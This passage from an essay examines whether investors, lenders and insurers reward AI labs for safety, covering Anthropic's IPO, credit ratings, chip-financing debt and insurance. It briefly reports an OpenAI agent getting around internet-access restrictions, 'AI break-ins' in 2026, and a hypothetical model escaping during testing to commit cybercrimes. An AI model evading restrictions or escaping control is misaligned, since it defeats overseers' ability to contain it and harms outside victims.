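This arrangement protects management from shareholders, whether they are impatient with a careful company or worried about a careless one. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school credits the agreement between founders and trustees with helping Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, though he adds that the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. It is less clear whether the founders and trustees would agree to a delay if Anthropic were behind, and outside shareholders will not get to decide.

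Investors may pay less for shares that give them less control. Before the IPO filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company has a legal duty to consider the public as well as its stockholders. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but thought the prospectus could move it to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. It wanted to know who would control the company and whether the trust would keep its role. Those facts matter to safety, but an investor might equally want them in order to judge how reliably the company would pursue profit.

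### Safety in the prospectus

An investor who wanted to pay more for a safer lab would find few useful numbers in Anthropic's prospectus. Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft in September for *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* and found no figure for what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear. It had separately reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Without similar figures from other labs, investors cannot tell whether that is a lot. Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

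The draft also shows why delay is expensive. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months and rivals release on schedule, a six-week delay could use up nearly a quarter of that period.

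Anthropic wrote that building safe AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Customers may pay for reliability. A bank, for instance, might choose the model that leaks less data. But customers have much less reason to pay for precautions against a model that escapes human control, because most of the benefit would go to other people. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow its development only together with its rivals, which suggests that the company does not expect the market to reward that kind of care by itself.

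### Anthropic's share price

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong when the company went public, but it had little visible connection with safety. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). This raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of $26 billion brought the total to $107.3 billion. The total rose to $119.5 billion after the banks took up additional shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

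More than half of the institutions that bid received no shares, according to Mint, so an investor who stayed away over safety would have left more for other bidders. The sceptics Krudy quotes gave reasons other than safety. One investment chief thought the valuation too high, given doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to hold off competitors. The investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, because shares in a new company are often a better buy long after it lists.

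On the first day alone, the share price changed by far more than any plausible discount for safety. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, so the sellers could have received about $13.9 billion more at that price. The table gives later prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* and two German reports, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*.

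| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at close | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| 25 November | $73.85 at lowest | AI shares had fallen the day before |
| 27 November | $91.88 at close | |
| 30 November | $106.45 at close | Anthropic delays training; AI shares recover |
| 3 December | $121.04 at close | Nasdaq 100 inclusion and OpenAI's missed target reported after close |
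| 4 December | $126.00 at close | Nvidia and other chip shares fall about 8% |

*Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) pointed to the company's governance and the supply of shares to explain the early fall. A day later the shares dropped below $83, but shares of other AI companies also fell. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported falls of 8% at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power.

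Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise looks at first like a reward for caution. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These were real sacrifices, and Anthropic made them without waiting for its rivals, which counts somewhat against thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

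But investors had other reasons to buy. MarketBeat listed Anthropic's growing revenue, a wider recovery in AI shares and its expected inclusion in the MSCI indexes as good news. Index funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins their index, whether or not the company is safe. MarketBeat classed the delay as neutral. The shares had also risen 24% from their low on 25 November to the close on 27 November, before Amodei's announcement.

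Even if investors disliked the delay, its effect on the share price might not have been visible. The shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $8 billion. If investors had expected the delay to cost Anthropic that entire amount, it should have lowered the share price by only about 0.6%, which could easily go unnoticed in a rise that large.

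On 4 December, Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% to a new high while chip shares fell, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was almost 20% short of its revenue target. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* attributes the rise to Anthropic's higher third-quarter sales, which were about $17 billion, compared with a reported $10 billion at OpenAI. Investors seem ready to reward one lab over another when they can compare revenue, but they have no equally clear way to compare safety.

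### OpenAI's valuation after its pause

OpenAI is still a private company, so investors agree on its value only when it raises money. In late September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026).

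The 64% increase has several possible explanations. Investors may have welcomed the pause, ignored it, or offered less than they would have without it. OpenAI's revenue had risen from a reported $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, which could explain much of the increase. The $1.4 trillion valuation was under discussion, and no sale had been completed at that price. OpenAI may have started the talks before the pause, in which case the valuation reflected older information.

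OpenAI's later results do not show whether caution cost it money. By late November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, barely higher than two months earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Shelving a model in September could have contributed to the slow growth, but The Wall Street Journal blamed the lukewarm reception of its next model, GPT-6.2.

### How researchers could test for a safety reward

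Researchers would need many more announcements than these to tell whether shareholders reward safer labs. The chemical study could average over 64 explosions, and most of the companies had long trading histories. Researchers usually want more than a hundred daily price changes to estimate how a share normally moves, but Anthropic announced its delay on its shares' seventh day of trading, when there were only five earlier changes to use.

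New shares are also very volatile, which makes an announcement's effect harder to distinguish from chance. The average effect should be at least about twice its standard error (its margin of random error). This requires roughly (2σ/a)² announcements, where σ is the typical daily movement that market news does not explain and a is the effect of the announcement. If σ is 6% and a is 1.3%, as in the chemical study, researchers need about 85 announcements. If σ falls to 1.5% as the company matures, they need six. An effect of 0.6% would take about 400 announcements at the higher volatility and 25 at the lower.

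The announcements would also have to be about safety alone. Amodei's announcement included a delay, a transfer of staff and proposals for regulation that would bind competitors too, and investors could have reacted to any of them. A surprise audit result would be a cleaner test, because it could change what investors believe about a lab's safety without changing its release dates. Researchers would also need to know exactly when each announcement was published. On 30 November the shares opened 5% higher and gained another 10% during the day, so the apparent reward depends on when investors read the essay.

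Researchers would then compare the lab with similar companies that had no safety news that day, but there are few good comparisons. OpenAI plans to delay going public until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, run many other businesses. Comparing the lab with a direct rival could also mislead researchers, because the rival's shares might rise if Anthropic had given it six weeks to catch up.

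A higher share price does not prove that a lab's cost of capital has fallen. Investors may pay more for a safer lab's shares because they expect it to earn more, by having fewer accidents or winning more customers, and still demand the same yearly return. To find out whether investors accept a lower return from safer labs, researchers would need a measure of safety to sort the labs beforehand, and would then have to follow the shares for years after the announcements.

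## Do lenders charge a less safe lab more?

Shareholders profit when a lab's gamble succeeds, but a lender gets only the agreed interest. The lender can lose most of the loan if the lab collapses, so it has a reason to charge more if poor safety makes a collapse more likely. However, the lenders and credit raters who have explained their view of Anthropic cite its spending, profits and short history.

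### How a lender sets an interest rate

A lender estimates how likely the borrower is to default, meaning to miss a payment, and how much of the money it would recover afterwards. Suppose safe government bonds pay 4%, a lab has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and lenders would recover 40% of what it owes. To do as well on average as with government bonds, a lender has to charge about 5.3%. A good approximation is

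interest rate ≈ safe rate + p · (1 − R)

where p is the chance of default and R is the fraction the lender recovers. Real lenders charge somewhat more, partly because defaults tend to come in bad years, when losses hurt most.

Collateral raises R. If the lender could seize and sell the lab's chips, and so recover 80%, it would need to charge only about 4.4%. Covenants are promises that help keep p low. For instance, a lab might promise to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings, and lenders could demand early repayment if it broke the promise.

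Many lenders also rely on credit ratings, which run from AAA down to D. Bonds rated BBB- or better are called investment grade, and those rated lower are called junk. Many pension funds and insurers will not buy junk bonds. NDTV Profit puts the American market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the junk market at $1.7 trillion. An upgrade from BB+ to BBB- therefore brings in far more potential buyers than any other single-step upgrade.

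Safety affects the interest rate mainly through p, the chance of default. If safeguards halve a 0.5% yearly chance that an accident bankrupts the lab, p falls by 0.25 percentage points, and lenders who would lose 60% of their money in a default can charge 15 basis points less. On $100 billion of debt, that saves the lab $150 million a year. This is the discount that made the $100 million safeguards worth buying in the earlier example. Lenders with good collateral, who would lose only 20%, could lower their rate by five basis points.

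### Why lenders have more to fear from disasters

Suppose a lab is worth $200 billion and owes $100 billion. It could release a model without finishing its tests, which has a 60% chance of raising the lab's value to $300 billion and a 40% chance of causing an accident that cuts it to $50 billion. The lab's expected value is still $200 billion, but the gamble moves $20 billion of that from lenders to shareholders.

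| | Model succeeds (60%) | Accident (40%) | Average | Without the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $200 billion | $0 | $120 billion | $100 billion |
| Lenders | $100 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion | $100 billion |

Economists call this risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling described it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Lenders who expect it charge more from the start or write covenants against it.

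The conflict is much weaker when a lab's debt is small compared with its value. If an accident cut Anthropic's value by 1.3%, the average drop after a chemical explosion, shareholders would lose about $22 billion and lenders almost nothing. Lenders would mainly fear an accident, or a government ban after one, destroying most of the business. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* adds that a high share price comforts lenders, but the lab still needs cash to repay its debt. Lenders could therefore worry if a regulator shut down a lab's models for months, even if shareholders expected the business to recover.

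Some of Anthropic's lenders also share in the gains. At the end of June, Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). It can sell another $77 billion of these notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Holders who expect to convert have much the same reasons as shareholders to welcome risky bets.

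### What Anthropic pays to borrow

Most of the known borrowing for Anthropic takes place outside the company. A separate company borrows money, buys chips, rents them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. In the first such deal, Big Sky, Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion. A second, Project North Star, raised $63 billion in October 2026. Senior lenders have the first claim on the chips and the rent, and junior lenders are paid from what remains.

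| Debt | Amount | Protection if Anthropic cannot pay | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sky, senior | about $31 billion | Broadcom's guarantee | 5.75% |
| Big Sky, junior | $4.4 billion | none from Broadcom | about 8.5% |
| North Star, senior | over $42 billion | Broadcom's guarantee | not reported |
| North Star, junior | $18 billion | none from Broadcom | above 10% |
| Bank credit line | up to $15 billion | guarantees and collateral, until Anthropic reaches investment grade | benchmark + 0.75 to 1.25 points |

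The Big Sky rates come from 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, which relays documents obtained by the Financial Times. The documents also show that Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of the three main rating agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade. KBRA had Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow, so it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. 许 reports that the rating's outlook was stable, but CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* reports that it was positive.

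KBRA rated North Star's junior debt BB+ and Morningstar DBRS rated it BB, one notch lower, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three main raters, had published no rating of Anthropic by late November. Bond-fund managers expected them to rate it in the BB range, according to Hindustan Times (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Amodei said he hoped Anthropic would eventually reach investment grade.

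The credit line shows that a better rating can be worth little. Its margin is 1.25 percentage points at BBB- and 0.75 at A, four notches higher. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the higher rating would save it $75 million a year. That is less than the cost of the $100 million safeguards, and less than half a day's revenue at the third-quarter average of about $184 million a day.

Anthropic's other commitments are far larger, at $900 billion. One percentage point of extra interest on that amount would be $9 billion a year, or about seven weeks of revenue. That is an upper limit, because the commitments are leases and purchases, not loans. The payments stretch to 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Suppliers may borrow to provide the chips and data centres and pass some of the interest on in their prices, but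 they do not finance all $900 billion at once.

The two chip deals allow a more realistic estimate. Together they raised $98 billion, but only about $22.4 billion of that is junior debt that depends on Anthropic's own ability to pay. One percentage point of interest on the junior debt is $224 million a year. Lenders would have to cut its rate by about 0.45 percentage points for the savings to cover the cost of the safeguards.

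### When a supplier guarantees the debt

Senior lenders in these deals have little reason to ask how safe Anthropic is, because Broadcom promises to cover their losses. Broadcom designs the chips with Google and has a much stronger credit rating than Anthropic. Before Big Sky closed, Semafor reported that the guaranteed part would pay 4.75–5%, close to what Broadcom paid on its own debt, while lenders were discussing 8.75–9% for the rest. The final gap narrowed to 2.75 percentage points, but lenders still priced the guaranteed part on Broadcom's credit and the rest on Anthropic's.

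The guarantee moves the risk to Broadcom. In North Star, Broadcom will make up any fall in the chips' value, up to the full senior debt. In Big Sky, it covers missed interest payments, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. If Broadcom bears all the losses on about $73 billion of senior debt, the safeguards in the earlier example would save it about $110 million a year (0.25% × 60% × $73 billion). That is slightly more than the safeguards cost, so Broadcom could profitably insist on them.

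But Broadcom also earns money by selling the chips, so a safety condition that slowed Anthropic's growth might cost Broadcom more in sales than it saved in expected losses. The published accounts of the two deals mention no safety conditions.

Guarantees can also fail. Semafor cites the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When raters downgraded the insurers, every bond they had guaranteed lost its rating too. If the same happened to a chipmaker that had guaranteed the debts of several labs, lenders would charge all of those labs more, and a lab would gain nothing by being careful.

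### The reasons lenders and raters gave

The Business Times quotes Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, as saying that Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt. He had doubts about its future commitments, short operating history and circular dealings with suppliers, some of which also finance it. Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management asked how anyone could price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion. NDTV Profit also lists Anthropic's losses and its dependence on a single line of business as concerns.

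KBRA has also published a list of what it considers when rating debt for AI computing. The list covers power costs, how soon chips become obsolete, whether somebody else would rent them, and how much depends on a single customer, but it doesn't include AI safety.

Safety could still have played a part in the ratings. KBRA did not publish its June rating, and only a few of its reasons have become public. KBRA says its unpublished ratings come with a written report, so investors in Big Sky may have read more of those reasons. Raters also have grounds to consider safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its finances.

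That warning appeared in the same prospectus as the company's spending commitments. Some analysts who had expected Anthropic to reach investment grade by the end of 2026 became more pessimistic after it updated its figures. Hindustan Times attributes the change to the financial disclosures and to information from Blackstone, not to the warnings about dangerous models.

The rise in junior yields, from about 8.5% in June to more than 10% in October, is not clear evidence that lenders penalized the AI break-ins disclosed in between, because North Star had four times as much junior debt to sell as Big Sky and lenders were becoming wary of AI companies in general. A bond manager at RBC told The Wall Street Journal in November that many of his peers had no appetite for the debt of big computing companies, according to Omni's *Wall Street räknar med att Anthropic får skräpstatus*. To isolate the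 effect of the break-ins, a researcher would need to compare two labs with similar finances, only one of which had suffered an incident.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the closest available comparison. It was also losing money, yet the three main credit rating agencies rated it between BBB and BBB+ when it listed in 2026. GlobalCapital notes that SpaceX had $94 billion in cash and $66 billion in liabilities, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling AI models. These differences could explain a better rating for SpaceX, regardless of which lab was safer.

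Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed for investment-grade ratings. Companies also pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies another reason to be lenient.

### OpenAI's effect on Oracle's rating

Credit rating agencies worry about what would happen if a lab failed. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, and on 9 July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026). If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be left with leases on huge data centres and have to find new tenants on worse terms. Moody's raised the same concern a year earlier, as Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI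 deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025) reported.

OpenAI was one reason for the downgrade, and Oracle's spending was another. Oracle planned to invest $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, compared with the $60 billion S&P had expected. S&P forecast that Oracle would spend nearly $42 billion more cash than it brought in. By then Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

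S&P's reasoning could even penalise caution. S&P said that OpenAI's ability to pay depended on its models remaining market leaders. If September's training pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra let a rival overtake OpenAI, OpenAI would look like a worse customer for Oracle on S&P's criteria, unless S&P believed that those decisions had also made a disaster less likely, and by enough to outweigh the lost sales.

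A lab's own debts can add to this pressure. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. It warned investors that slow growth could make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. A lab that is close to missing a payment has a strong reason to release its next model on time.

OpenAI may pay little of any extra interest that Oracle's lenders charge for OpenAI's risk. Oracle pays that interest first, and it can raise prices for all its customers. It has also begun asking some customers to pay in advance, which protects Oracle however the customer behaves. Other lenders lend less. SoftBank reportedly had to cut a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value them, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

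Lenders can also be exposed to a lab indirectly. In May, KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of debt for a data centre in Michigan, where Oracle guarantees the rent. Anyone who relies on that guarantee relies partly on Oracle's AI customers, including OpenAI.

### How Moody's responded to the Equifax breach

Credit raters have penalised a company for a security failure before. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American company that collects credit histories. They got in through a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix. In May 2019, Moody's changed the outlook on Equifax's rating from stable to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely.

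Moody's pointed to the cost of the breach. Equifax had just set aside $690 million for lawsuits and fines, and Moody's expected it to spend about $400 million on security in each of the next two years. Moody's said it was the first time a cyberattack had been a named factor in a change of outlook.

Moody's imposed the penalty about twenty months after Equifax disclosed the breach, and did not change the rating itself at that point. It was responding to the cost of the breach rather than the carelessness that led to it. MSCI, which scores companies on environmental and social risks for investors, had already given Equifax its lowest grade in 2016 because of weak data security. One correct warning does not prove that MSCI can predict breaches, but at least some of the information lenders needed was available.

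Huang and Wang found in *Do Banks Price Firms' Data Breaches?* (2021) that banks charged higher interest and imposed more covenants on companies that had reported data breaches. Among these companies, those that did more to fix the problem got better terms. This is close to what advocates want for AI, except that the banks acted only after a breach.

A serious incident might not cost a large lab enough to worry lenders. Equifax's data breach cost it $690 million, about a fifth of its yearly revenue. A fifth of Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be nearly $14 billion, about nine times its copyright settlement.

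### Could a contract tie interest to safety?

Lenders could write a reward for safety into the loan without waiting for raters to act. Some already do this for environmental goals. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate falls if the borrower meets a target, such as lower carbon emissions, and often rises if the borrower misses it. The change is usually a few basis points. Sustainability-linked bonds typically pay investors an extra 25 basis points a year if the company misses its target.

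Companies sometimes pay more interest when they miss a target tied to their bonds. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target after burning more coal during Europe's energy crisis. Missing the target raised the interest rate on about $11 billion of its bonds by 0.25 percentage points, which costs roughly $27 million a year, very little for a company of Enel's size.

A company can save more by promising to meet a sustainability target than it pays for missing it. Kölbel and Lambillon estimated in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022) that early issuers of sustainability-linked bonds saved an average of 29 basis points compared with ordinary bonds. On a ten-year, $1 billion bond, that comes to $29 million. If the company misses its target halfway through, it pays an extra 25 basis points for five years, or $12.5 million, which still leaves it $16.5 million better off than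 with an ordinary bond.

Companies can weaken the penalty further by choosing a late target date or keeping the right to repay the bond early. Ul Haq and Doumbia documented both practices in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022). In 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned about weak incentives and unambitious targets in sustainability-linked loans. Banks may accept an easy target because the loan counts towards their own green lending goals.

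A safety-linked loan to a lab would need much larger rate changes. On Anthropic's $15 billion credit line, a change of five basis points is worth $7.5 million a year, and 25 basis points is worth $37.5 million. Paying for the $100 million safeguards would take a cut of 67 basis points, more than the whole difference in rates between BBB- and A. A cut of 25 basis points on all $98 billion in the two chip deals would be worth $245 million a year, but the senior lenders have no reason to offer it while Broadcom guarantees their repayment.

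If the interest rate rose with the number of reported incidents, a lab could save money by looking less hard for incidents or by not reporting them. Lenders could instead tie the rate to a target that outsiders can check, such as finishing independent tests before each release. They should probably not keep the extra interest a lab pays for missing its target, because a lender that profits from a miss has less reason to prevent it. That money could go to a fund for safety research or for victims.

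Lenders could also write a safeguard into the loan as a covenant. A lab might promise not to release a model until outside testers had finished their work, and lenders could demand their money back if it broke that promise. This is a bigger threat than a few extra basis points of interest, but lenders might not carry it out. If the model is selling well, they are likely to be repaid, and forcing the lab to find $15 billion at once could make a default more likely. They might waive the covenant for a fee instead. A lab with more than $200 billion in cash could also refuse the covenant and borrow elsewhere.

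Credit raters could make a less safe lab pay more to borrow without any new contract. S&P has published the conditions that would lead it to downgrade Oracle again, including debt that stays above 4.5 times earnings. It could do the same for a lab and include a safety failure, such as losing control of a model's files, among the conditions. The margin on Anthropic's credit line follows its rating, so a downgrade would automatically raise what its banks charge. But a rater's job is to predict whether lenders will be repaid, so it should include only failures that threaten repayment, which would leave out many that harm the public.

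## How does insurance change behaviour, and has it made other industries safer?

A liability insurer has to pay whenever a lab owes compensation that its policy covers, even if the lab is thriving, whereas a lender loses money only if the lab cannot repay its debts. Insurers therefore have a more direct interest than lenders in the harm a lab does to other people, and more ways to act on it. More than a century of evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance makes people safer.

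### What goes into a premium

An insurer has to recover three costs. It pays claims. It pays staff to sell policies, inspect customers and settle disputes. It also has to hold capital for a bad year, and the investors who supply the capital want a better return than safe bonds would give them. The premium is roughly

expected claims + r · K + expenses

where K is the capital held against the policy and r is the extra yearly return that investors want on it.

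As Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. The table applies that rule to an insurer that covers only AI labs. In this example, each lab has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million claim, accidents at different labs are independent, r is 8%, and expenses are $2 million per lab.

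| | One lab | Five labs | 100 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per lab | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay in a year | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Capital per lab | $495 million | $95 million | $15 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $39.6 million | $7.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Expenses | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Premium | $46.6 million | $14.6 million | $8.2 million |

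With one customer, the insurer needs almost the full $500 million, because the 1% chance of a claim is higher than the 0.5% chance of failure the rule allows. With 100 customers, it needs to be ready for only four claims, since five or more in a year would be very unlikely.

Real insurers also cover storms and car crashes, which rarely coincide with an AI accident, so the same capital can back several kinds of policy. The one-lab premium is therefore an upper limit. But if a flaw in shared software could hit all five labs at once, the insurer would need as much capital for each lab as it would to insure one lab alone, and the premium per lab would return to $46.6 million.

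The cost of capital also limits how much premiums fall when labs reduce their risk. If all five labs halved their risk, expected claims would fall by $2.5 million per lab, but the insurer would still need enough capital to pay one claim. The premium would therefore fall by only 16%, from $14.6 million to $12.3 million.

### How an insurer can influence its customers

A precaution might cost a lab $1 million a year and halve its 1% annual chance of a $500 million claim. An uninsured lab that could pay the claim would take the precaution, because it saves an average of $2.5 million a year. A fully insured lab whose premium stays the same would save nothing, so it wouldn't. This effect is called moral hazard, and insurers have several ways to limit it.

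A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of each claim. With a $100 million deductible, the precaution saves the lab only $0.5 million a year, still less than it costs. For the precaution to save the lab more than it costs, the deductible would have to exceed $200 million, which would leave the lab bearing more than 40% of the loss it wanted to insure.

Risk-based pricing can achieve the same result with full cover. If the precaution earns a $2 million discount, the lab comes out $1 million ahead. But the insurer has to verify that the lab uses the precaution all year.

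Insurers can also require precautions as a condition of cover. Checking every customer beforehand is expensive, so they often accept the answers on an application and investigate only after a claim. If the customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. That threat encourages honest answers, but if an insurer refused to pay an AI lab's claim, the lab's victims could receive less money.

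Some insurers inspect their customers. According to the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, pollution insurers send engineers to examine how landfills are built and how waste is handled. An insurer can also refuse to sell cover, but this stops a dangerous activity only if the customer needs the policy, perhaps because the law or a business partner requires it. If nothing required it to have insurance, a lab with $200 billion in cash could carry on uninsured.

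Finally, insurers can pay for research into preventing losses. Suppose a $30 million project would reduce claims across the industry by $100 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $20 million, so it would not pay for the project alone. Five such insurers could profitably share the cost, but each would rather let the others pay.

An insurer may find it easier to charge its customers more than to change their behaviour. If a lab's average annual claims rise from $5 million to $15 million, the insurer can raise the premium and stay profitable. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, although each one gains in the short term by reducing its own customers' claims. An industry that earns a 10% profit on $1 billion of premiums makes $100 million. If accidents and premiums both halve, it makes $50 million at the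 same margin.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

In their Cato Institute article, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, whereas a government agency that sets a poor standard does not pay for the resulting accidents. Competition also pushes insurers to look for cheap precautions, because an insurer that finds one can require it, charge lower premiums and win customers.

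Insurers can also be more flexible than governments, which usually require the same precaution from everyone. An insurer can offer a discount for taking a precaution and let each customer decide, so those who can take it cheaply do so and the others pay higher premiums.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's best example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. Owners buy too few because they ignore that benefit. An insurer that covers many of those other cars gains from it, and so has a reason to offer a discount for the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that these discounts were often around 20%.

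A review of their work in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, noted that some of their claims had not yet been tested empirically. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Trout cites among the critics, object that many of the examples leave out the accidents that insurance itself causes. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, and the number rises to 130 because its firms grow careless once they are insured. If the insurer's inspections then bring the number down to 110, they have prevented 20 accidents, but the industry still has ten more than it had without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers' efforts almost always work this way, reducing only some of the harm that insurance adds.

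The critics also point to cases where insurers underpriced risk to gain customers, failed to coordinate, or helped customers avoid blame through box-ticking and secrecy. Settling the dispute for any particular industry would require knowing how careful its firms would be without insurance.

### Trout's framework

Trout begins with that question. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if labs bought more insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research. He counts insurance as a success only if insurers' efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. If firms already took the right amount of care, insurers could not improve on it, so he looks for reasons firms take too little.

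| Why a lab may take too little care | What an insurer could do about it |
|---|---|
| It could not pay for all the harm | Charge for the expected harm in advance, up to the policy limit |
| It is racing rivals for customers | Require the same minimum precautions from every lab it covers |
| Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy the results | Pay for research and share it among its customers |
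| One lab's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | Check every lab, including those that would gamble with the others' reputation |
| Its leaders are overconfident about rare disasters | Estimate the risk statistically and price it |
| Its managers expect to leave before a disaster happens | Turn a distant loss into a bill that arrives this year |

Trout expects insurers to help least when the victims are the lab's own customers, who would notice frequent problems and can already punish a careless lab by leaving. He expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt people who aren't its customers. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-ins of 2026 were a milder version of this.

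Whether insurers improve safety depends on the customers, the kind of risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Competing insurers may weaken their standards to keep customers, and may have too few claims to learn from. Trout also thinks insurance works best when the law makes one party pay for an accident regardless of fault, because this leaves lawyers less to argue about.

He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer but probably won't without government intervention. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the labs, that covers a few major developers for the disasters ordinary policies exclude. The law would require labs to buy this cover and bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer that the lab itself owns, to meet the requirement, because a lab that insures itself gets no outside scrutiny.

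The labs' finances have changed since Trout wrote. He assumed that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and thought a sudden bill of that size might bankrupt a start-up such as Anthropic. Anthropic now has about ten times that amount in cash. Victims could collect damages of up to $20 billion from the lab itself, so a policy would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem. The benefit of insurance would have to come from the other rows of the table.

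A single insurer would also lack the competitive pressure that Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument relies on. A mutual at least returns any savings to its members. But the members would choose its directors, and labs in a hurry might choose lenient ones.

### Fuel tanks and cars

The best evidence for risk-based pricing comes from petrol stations in Michigan. Underground fuel tanks corrode and leak into groundwater, and American station owners have to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states helped them through public funds that charged the same for a leak-prone tank as for a safe one. Michigan closed its fund to new leaks in 1995, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak.

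*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, which switched from a public fund to private insurance, with those in Illinois, which kept its public fund. It estimated that the switch cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. At the average clean-up cost of $125,000 given in the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, that saved roughly $400 million.

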